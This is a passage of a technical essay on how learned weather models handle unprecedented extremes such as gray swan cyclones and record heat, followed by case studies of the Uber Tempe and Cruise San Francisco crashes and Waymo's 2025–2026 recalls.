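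A learned weather model contains no such equations. Its training data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that combines past observations with a physics-based model. Training typically covers the years since 1979. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, describe most such models as learning a function *f* that gives the change from one state of the atmosphere to the next:

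x(t + Δt) = x(t) + f(x(t))

Here x(t) is the state at time *t*, and the step Δt is often 6 or 12 hours. The model then uses its own output as the next input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 six-hour steps. Learned models need far less computing than physics-based ones, but Beucler and colleagues point out that physics-based models still help produce their training data and, in most cases, the starting state of each new forecast.

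### Why a low average error favours mild forecasts

Many learned models minimise the mean squared error. If *Y* is the temperature that will occur and *x* is the forecast, the expected squared error is

E[(x − Y)²] = variance of Y + (x − mean of Y)²

The forecast has no effect on the first term, so the best *x* is the mean of *Y*. Suppose there is an 80% chance of 30 °C and a 20% chance of 40 °C. Forecasting the mean, 32 °C, gives an expected squared error of 16. Forecasting 30 °C gives 20, and forecasting 40 °C gives 80. If the local record is 38 °C, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 6 °C below the record, even though there is a 20% chance of breaking it.

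The same loss also leads models to blur storms on the map. Beucler and colleagues explain that a forecast with a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place is penalized twice, once where it misses the real storm and once where it predicts a storm that isn't there. A forecast with a weaker, more spread-out storm is penalized less.

A model that forecasts the mean of the possible outcomes can predict too mild a storm even if it has learned the odds of each outcome perfectly. Its forecast can also be too mild because the training data contained no storm as strong. Forecasting a range of outcomes instead would solve the first problem but not necessarily the second.

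### Removing the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) isolated the second problem in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. Nobody can check a forecast of a storm that has never happened, so the researchers created artificial gray swans by removing real storms from the training data of FourCastNet, a learned model that forecasts in 6-hour steps.

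The researchers measured a cyclone's strength by its air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) in the tropics corresponds roughly to a cyclone of Category 3 or above on the five-category hurricane scale, and one below 970 hPa to Category 5. The researchers made five training sets from the 1979–2015 data and trained five models on each, with each model starting from different random values.

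| Training set | Data removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random | A random 25%, sparing all the strong cyclones | About the same as Full |
| No strong cyclones | Every sample below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics (25%) | Strengthening nearly stops at about 980 hPa |
| No strong Western Pacific cyclones | Samples below 988 hPa in that basin | Storms there strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |
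| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | Samples below 988 hPa in that basin | Storms there strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |

The test covered 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Each of the five models in a group started from 51 slightly different versions of the initial weather, which gave 5,100 forecasts per group for each starting phase of the storms. Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours in 2023, is a typical case. Almost all the forecasts from the Full and Random models reached Category 5, though about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones showed Lee weakening at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days.

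The same thing happened with all 20 storms. When the forecast began after a storm had already passed the 988 hPa threshold, these models weakened it towards the range in their training data. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down. A shortage of data can't explain the results, because the Random models had an equally small training set.

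The models trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. An average score would therefore not have revealed that they underestimated the intensity of strong cyclones, and nothing in the forecasts indicated it. A forecaster using one of these models would have expected a Category 3 storm when a Category 5 was coming.

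### What carried over from one ocean to another

The models that lacked strong cyclones in only one basin did much better. They forecast strengthening for every storm tested in that basin, and for 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms they matched the models trained on all the data. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs indirectly encode location, so a model could have learned that very strong storms occur in only one ocean. They suggest that the remaining gap may exist because these models had fewer intense storms to learn from.

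The training set without strong tropical cyclones still included many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but these did not help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released by condensing moisture, while storms at higher latitudes get theirs from temperature contrasts between air masses, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

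The experiment suggests that a model can apply a pattern in a new place if it has learned from events with similar dynamics and comparable strength. It is much less able to extend a pattern to events stronger than any in its training data. Both cases are covariate shift, because the physics linking one state to the next stays the same, so an engineer cannot use that label to determine whether a model will predict such events well.

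The rain that fell on Dubai in 2024 is consistent with this. It was unprecedented there, yet Google DeepMind's learned model GraphCast predicted it well, possibly because similar extremes had occurred in other regions. Learned models can also have trouble with storms that move in unusual ways. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Huawei's model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but worse when a typhoon made a rare sudden turn.

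Sun and colleagues tested only one fairly old model on one type of weather. They expect other learned models to fail similarly because those models learn in the same way, but they have not shown this.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) looked for the problem in a much larger set of events in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The final version was published in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, HRES. They defined a record as any temperature or wind speed beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for the same place and calendar month. Counting each grid cell and time separately, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345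 wind records in 2020 on land outside Antarctica.

Across all weather in 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), with the widest gap a few days ahead. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the local maximum in the training data.

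A later study that Zhang co-wrote, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), shows the size of the gap more clearly. It applies the same definition of a record to 2022 and includes Aurora, a newer learned model. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of actual records that the model missed, and the second is the share of its forecast records that did not happen.

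| Model | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% / 65% | 49% / 46% | 62% / 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% / 50% | 70% / 37% | 91% / 68% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% / 50% | 94% / 43% | 96% / 76% |
| Aurora | 73% / 29% | 65% / 22% | 90% / 36% |

HRES missed the fewest records of each type, but it also raised many false alarms. It forecast 52% more heat records than occurred, while Aurora forecast 62% fewer. A test limited to days when a record fell doesn't count false alarms, so it favors models that forecast extremes too often. In the earlier example, a forecaster who always said 40 °C would have a perfect score on the record days. Forecasting too many records cannot fully explain HRES's advantage, since it forecast about the right number of cold and wind records. Zhang and colleagues had also run checks that included false alarms, and HRES still did better.

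When Biegert and colleagues used a score that includes false alarms, the learned models did better than the others at longer lead times. That score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, which seems the wrong way round for storm warnings. They also assessed separately how well each model distinguishes more extreme situations from less extreme ones and how well its numbers match what happens. The models were all similar on the first measure. Most of the difference came from the second, which a statistical correction can sometimes improve.

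The growing error is weaker evidence of a cap than it appears. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of the mean will be too low on days picked because they turned out extreme, and that the error can grow as the selection becomes stricter. The 32 °C forecast in the example was the best possible, yet it was 8 degrees too low on every record day.

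### Forecasting a range of outcomes

The models in Zhang and colleagues' study each gave a single forecast. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher not involved in the study, called them an "older generation" in Tandon's (2026) *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. Newer learned models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts, as weather services already do with physics-based models. In the earlier example, about a fifth of an ensemble's forecasts should show 40 °C, which would reveal the chance of a record.

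Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two such learned models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records, depending on lead time, were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the learned models. The average of the physics-based ensemble had a typical error of 2.8 to 4.1 °C on these records, compared with 1.4 to 2.9 °C for the learned models. A simple statistical correction, fitted on earlier years, gave the physics-based ensemble results similar to those of the learned models on both measures, but the learned models still did better on scores that also count false alarms.

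Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles, also on weather from 2022, and found them better than the physics-based one for record heat and cold at nearly all lead times. The results for wind were mixed. For heat, the advantage grew as they raised the threshold further above the old record. At the highest threshold, however, there were only 28 cases, and much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. On those 28 cases, Google's WeatherNext 2, one of the strongest learned models, had an error score 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's in two-day forecasts.

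The results also depend on the choice of reference data. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational estimate of current conditions, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The learned models had a clear lead when judged against the operational estimate, but their lead was inconsistent against ERA5. They also did better when judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which neither learned model had trained on directly.

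These results greatly weaken the claim that learned models cannot forecast records. They are consistent with the cyclone experiment, because a local record may be ordinary weather somewhere else. A temperature that London has never had may be common in Madrid, and a globally trained model has data from both. Forecasting it well would be more like the success between oceans than like extrapolating beyond all known strengths. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on such extrapolation, and suggest removing extreme events from the training data as a further test.

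### Recent hurricane seasons

Learned models have been most impressive in actual use at forecasting tropical cyclones. In 2025 the Atlantic had three Category 5 hurricanes, the second-highest number on record (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*). TechSpot's *Google AI weather model outperforming US supercomputer forecasts* reported a preliminary analysis of 13 storms in which Google DeepMind's model had an average five-day position error of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the GFS. The DeepMind model was also the best for intensity that season, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), and it made forecasters more confident in issuing unusually aggressive warnings before Hurricane Melissa.

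Not every learned model has had this success. ECMWF's learned model was excellent at forecasting storm tracks in 2025 but showed essentially no skill at forecasting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). In the 2026 season up to September 6, DeepMind's model matched the official intensity forecasts, but a method that combines several models did better, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

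Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) examined FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, in more detail in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. FGN gave better probabilities for a storm's location than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. But at short and medium lead times, the strongest winds in FGN's global forecasts were too weak on average, while those in the physics-based ensemble were closer to the reference.

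Successful forecasts during hurricane seasons are good evidence that learned models are useful in dangerous weather, but they don't directly test extrapolation, because the usual training data already include Category 5 storms. As of late 2026, learned ensembles are ahead on ordinary weather, cyclone tracks and many local temperature records, but their lead is less reliable on extreme wind. None of the 2026 comparisons repeated the removal experiment with a newer model, so its main finding still stands.

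### Simulated extremes and hybrid models

FourCastNet forecast Category 5 storms fairly well when its training data included some, so an obvious remedy is to add examples that the historical record lacks. Sun and colleagues consider it more promising to generate these storms with physics-based models than to give rare events more weight during training, because an event missing from the data has no examples to weight.

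Very strong storms are rare in simulations too, so Sun and colleagues suggest rare-event sampling, in which researchers run many simulations, continue the ones that seem to be heading towards an extreme and drop the others. A learned model can help choose which to continue, since it runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physics-based one. Researchers then add the resulting storms to the learned model's training set.

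Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started from a real storm instead. They made small changes to the initial conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until a weather model produced a storm with a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the American East Coast in 2012. The simulated storm's minimum pressure was more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Such a storm is only as realistic as the model that produces it, so it needs checking before anyone uses it as training data.

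Hybrid models combine learned and physics-based parts. Some keep the equations for large-scale motion and use a neural network for processes that physics-based models only approximate. Others use physics to add detail. *3DTCR* (2026) describes a model, trained on detailed physical simulations of Western Pacific cyclones, that sharpens the blurred storms in Fuxi's forecasts. The model also strengthened the winds in one storm in the eastern Pacific and one in the Atlantic, but there was no detailed reference to check the added structure against.

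Another approach is to penalise a learned model during training when it breaks a physical law, but this might make its forecasts more physically consistent without making the storms strong enough. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's winds and pressures near the centre of a strong cyclone did not balance as physics requires, and that this was equally true of the models that forecast Category 5 storms fairly well and those that failed.

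For now, Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and learned models side by side. A large disagreement between them could alert a forecaster to look more closely, a check that the models in the cyclone experiment lacked. Zhang and colleagues also found that the learned models tended to make errors on the same records, possibly because they had trained on the same data, so a second learned model would be a weaker check.

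## Two driverless-car crashes whose inner workings were published: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

A forecaster can compare a weather model's forecast with other models before anyone acts on it, but a driverless car acts on its own reading of the road many times a second. After two serious crashes, investigators published enough of the cars' internal records to show what the software was computing at each moment. In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but never identified her as a pedestrian. In San Francisco, a driverless taxi run by Cruise stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then carried out a preset safety manoeuvre with her underneath it.

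### Tempe: a new label, a new object

On the evening of 18 March 2018, the Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across the road, the broadcaster KPBS (2019) reported. There was no crosswalk there. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, obtained the car's data from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from this data.

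The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The software labelled each detected object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its recent positions and from a goal that the software assigned according to the label. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary.

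Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, which were needed to work out its direction. Several positions in a row would have shown Herzberg moving sideways across the lanes, but her label kept changing.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
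| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software did not predict that the pedestrian would be in the car's path. It then planned to steer around her to the right, as if she were standing still. Three tenths of a second later, she had walked too far for that plan to work.

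The lost history explains only some of these errors. When a label lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because vehicles and bicycles usually do. Even the right label might not have led to a correct prediction, because the software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's movements, but only if it kept labelling that person a pedestrian.

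Uber's staff knew that people crossed in the middle of a block. The company's test drivers met them routinely and trained for them with motorised dummies, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated. The event was unanticipated only in the sense that the software was not properly designed to handle it, a flaw that a more careful developer could have fixed.

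A runtime monitor could also have slowed the car in response to the changing labels alone. A system that labels an object a vehicle, then unknown, then a vehicle again and then a bicycle has failed to identify it.

### One second without braking

When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but no sound alerted the driver when it began.

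Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision without exceeding a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. If it could not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The distance a car needs to stop is

v² / (2 × a)

where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration. At 43 miles per hour (mph), or 19.3 metres per second, this gives 19.3² / 14, or about 27 metres. The recorded speeds imply that Herzberg was only about 22 metres away. The collision therefore counted as unavoidable, and the software never braked hard.

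The car hit her at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, braking at the permitted maximum from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have reduced this to about 18 mph, but a separate limit on how quickly the braking could build up would have kept it above 30 mph. Uber later raised that limit fourfold, removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when this could only make a collision less severe.

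The design left emergencies of this kind to the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

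The National Transportation Safety Board named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. The contributing factors included Uber's poor oversight of its drivers, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and the decision by the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. Blaming the driver is reasonable because the test car's design relied on her. But Uber was developing the system to drive by itself, and the software's failure matters more in judging whether it could.

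Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real results might have been worse, but a track test by the British firm Thatcham Research also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed substantially. Volvo's ordinary driver aid would probably have done better here than Uber's far more ambitious system.

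### San Francisco: a collision in the next lane

Cruise (2024) released a review of the San Francisco crash by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from both documents and drew more critical conclusions.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

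Unlike Uber's software, Cruise's had correctly identified the pedestrian, and it had been tracking her for over half a minute. Nearly five seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But it compared each path only with the Cruise car's own route, and did not check whether the Nissan might hit her or where she might then land.

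The Nissan struck her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. By then the Cruise software was identifying her only intermittently. The car began to brake a quarter of a second before impact, after detecting that something occupied the space ahead, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

Exponent and Koopman differ on whether the car could have avoided the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that the car needed to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, when she had only just landed in its lane, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that fast reactions are supposed to be an advantage of driverless cars, and that this one took about half a second to respond. It had also missed earlier reasons to slow down. While she was walking through its lane, it sped up by 8 mph because it predicted she would be gone in time. Koopman's argument is stronger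 on the missed warnings than on the reaction time, since braking early enough after she landed would have required an almost immediate response. A car that had slowed when she became stuck in the next lane would have had more time.

### The pull-over

The car's next movement is harder to defend. Cruise had programmed its cars to choose among several responses to a collision, depending on its severity. The car would make an emergency stop and stay put after a serious collision, but pull over into the outermost lane to get clear of traffic after a less serious one. The industry calls the goal of such a fallback a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, which need not be the least risky option.

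To estimate the severity of the crash, the software used the object's last known position to determine which part of the car had been hit. The woman was lying on the ground in front of the car, where its lidar sensors could barely detect her. Only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in view. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, which required the car to pull over.

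The car should still have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the car's position as a suitable place to stop.

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again less than a tenth of a second later. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. One of its side cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never identified or tracked them.

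Better labelling would not have prevented this. Exponent notes that after a collision, Cruise's software sensibly treated anything other than a vehicle or large object as a possible person. The relabelling that caused Uber's software to fail made no difference here. Cruise's software was wrong about where she was, and it started to pull over without establishing that nobody was under the car.

Wray and colleagues objected earlier that fallbacks in general have design assumptions of their own. Here a wrong assumption caused serious harm. Koopman has no doubt that the pull-over made the woman's injuries much worse. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been some sort of impact and would have investigated before driving on.

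Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but this was too late because it was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for such help after any collision. A stationary car can block traffic, and Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier breakdowns in busy streets may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move away quickly, but a short delay would have caused very little disruption in this case.

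A much simpler check stopped the car. The woman's body was obstructing a rear wheel, so the wheel turned at a different rate from the others. After about four seconds of movement, the accumulated difference triggered a fault mode that brought the car to a halt. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet, according to remarks the review attributes to Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt. The check did not depend on knowing what was wrong, which is an advantage in an event nobody has anticipated, but it worked only after the dragging had begun.

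### What the repairs covered

Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new version identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation is weak evidence about other unanticipated events, because the engineers already knew what they had to fix. Allowing for people who cross away from crosswalks corrects one omission, but keeping earlier positions should help with any moving object that the software cannot identify.

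Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. According to Cruise's description of the fault, quoted by the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, a car might try to pull over when it should stay still, for instance after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground.

Cruise estimated that without an update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. If such collisions happen at random, averaging one every 10 million miles, the chance of having none in five million miles is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. At one every 100 million miles, it is about 95%. Test driving on that scale would probably not have revealed the fault, even if the true rate was somewhat higher than Cruise estimated.

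The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether the company should take its cars off the road until they could detect people underneath them. Vogt and another executive decided that the data did not justify doing so, given the fleet's overall safety record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Koopman objects that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. The rarity of such a crash did not justify leaving a known fault in place, though rarity does matter when judging a fleet's total harm.

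Neither programme survives in its original form. Uber resumed testing in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, and agreed two years later to sell the unit to a rival, Aurora. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. According to Cruise, one reason was the regulator's allegation that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Vogt resigned and the company laid off 24% of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

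## Waymo's robotaxis at road works, floods and emergency scenes, 2025 to 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is by far the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States. Its cars make more than half a million trips a week, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, so they often encounter unusual situations. The public evidence about its software is less detailed than for the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco, and consists mainly of recall filings in which Waymo briefly explains each fault to the regulator, NHTSA. Waymo owns all the cars, and in these recalls it updated their software or restricted where they could drive.

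The table covers five recalls. The details up to June 2026 come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo later amended. The November details come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

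| Filed | Cars | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on while a school bus still showed its stop signals | Software update, 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane on faster roads | Limits on where and when the cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
| 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones at speed | Software update, 16 to 29 June 2026 |
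| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | No driverless freeway trips, with a final remedy to follow |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Setting off against a stop signal from an officer directing traffic | Software update, completed on 6 November 2026 |

### School buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and must stay stopped. Waymo's cars usually stopped, but some then drove on because of a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The feature had not caused this behaviour until August 2025, when Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus, or of another priority vehicle, and moved to clear the path.

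The first known case occurred on 22 September 2025, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. The company knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions resulting from the fault.

The Austin school district asked Waymo to suspend its service around schools. Waymo declined and said its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended", as Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported. By late January, cameras on the district's buses had recorded 23 violations, some of them after the recall, according to Education Week (2026).

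One of the later violations had a different cause, a wrong answer from a remote employee. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

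This kind of help is called remote assistance. A person at a distance gives the car information or advice while the software continues to drive. The person reviews a situation only when the software sends a request. This can fail if the software detects no problem and sends no request, or if the person gives a wrong answer. In Austin, the software did the difficult part by stopping for the bus and requesting confirmation, and the human reviewer made the error.

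NHTSA is examining whether the 2025 repair worked, because most of the reported violations happened after Waymo installed it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is fairly encouraging because the period includes the start of a new school year, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it.

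### A power cut and a flooded road

In December 2025 a fire cut power to much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic lights. They blocked streets and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026). Waymo shut down its service, and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually.

Stopping is a reasonable fallback for one car that can't determine how to proceed, but a power cut puts many cars in that position at once, and the stopped cars block one another and other traffic. Remote assistance is also weakest then, because a team large enough for an ordinary day may be too small when cars across a whole district need help. Testing one car at one dark traffic light would not reveal either problem.

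The flood incident in San Antonio, Texas, involved only one car. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down before driving in, so the fault was in its response to the hazard rather than in detecting it.

Waymo first narrowed the cars' operational design domain, leaving their response to floodwater unchanged. On the day of the incident, it changed their maps and weather rules to exclude places and weather conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. This is quick and needs no new ability, but it relies on somebody predicting where the water will be. CBS News reported that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets, so the first exclusions apparently didn't cover enough.

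### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. At a press event beforehand, its engineering director Pierre Kreitmann said that construction and police activity, among other things, can be different on freeways. He said Waymo had studied all these cases and made sure its software could handle them, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

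In the first recorded failures, in Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up.

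According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the software in the Bay Area incidents may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. More varied training images might correct a failure to recognise a row of cones, but better perception would not help if the car recognised the cones and drove through them because its software gave priority to avoiding something else.

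The software update addressed both by improving recognition of construction zones, raising their priority, and making cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also arranged for remote staff to do more if a car entered a zone. Freeway trips resumed from 25 June.

They lasted less than five months. According to Rivers, Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, police on Interstate 280 were driving slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic when a Waymo car tried to pass them, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

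Waymo tightened its limits on freeway driving the same day. Three days later three more cars drove into a construction zone marked with cones, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". When the ban became public on 17 November, Waymo said it was stopping driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. None of the 11 incidents that autumn caused a collision or an injury.

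### An officer hidden from view

The other November recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. The Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car set off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026).

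The software had recognised the signal correctly but stopped obeying it once the officer was out of sight. Uber's test car in Tempe had a similar weakness, because it stopped using a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. A human driver knows that an order to stop still applies when a lorry hides the person who gave it, but a system that relies too heavily on its current sensor readings has to be given that knowledge separately.

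### Whether anyone could have foreseen these events

Few of these incidents were unanticipated. Kreitmann had named freeway construction before Waymo's first paid freeway trip. Waymo had written rules for school buses, and its software could recognise floodwater and an officer's signal.

In the school bus cases, Waymo's software had one behaviour for staying put and another for getting out of the way, and it gave priority to the wrong one. Nobody seems to have foreseen how an old software feature would interact with a new prediction method in an ordinary street scene. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes the cars as encountering new situations that "they have no script to handle", which is a less accurate description of these cases.

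Waymo's executives have tended to stress that the events were unusual. In November 2025 its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called a school-bus incident an "edge case", according to Baron. A year later the company described its freeway failures as "largely isolated incidents", Potter reported.

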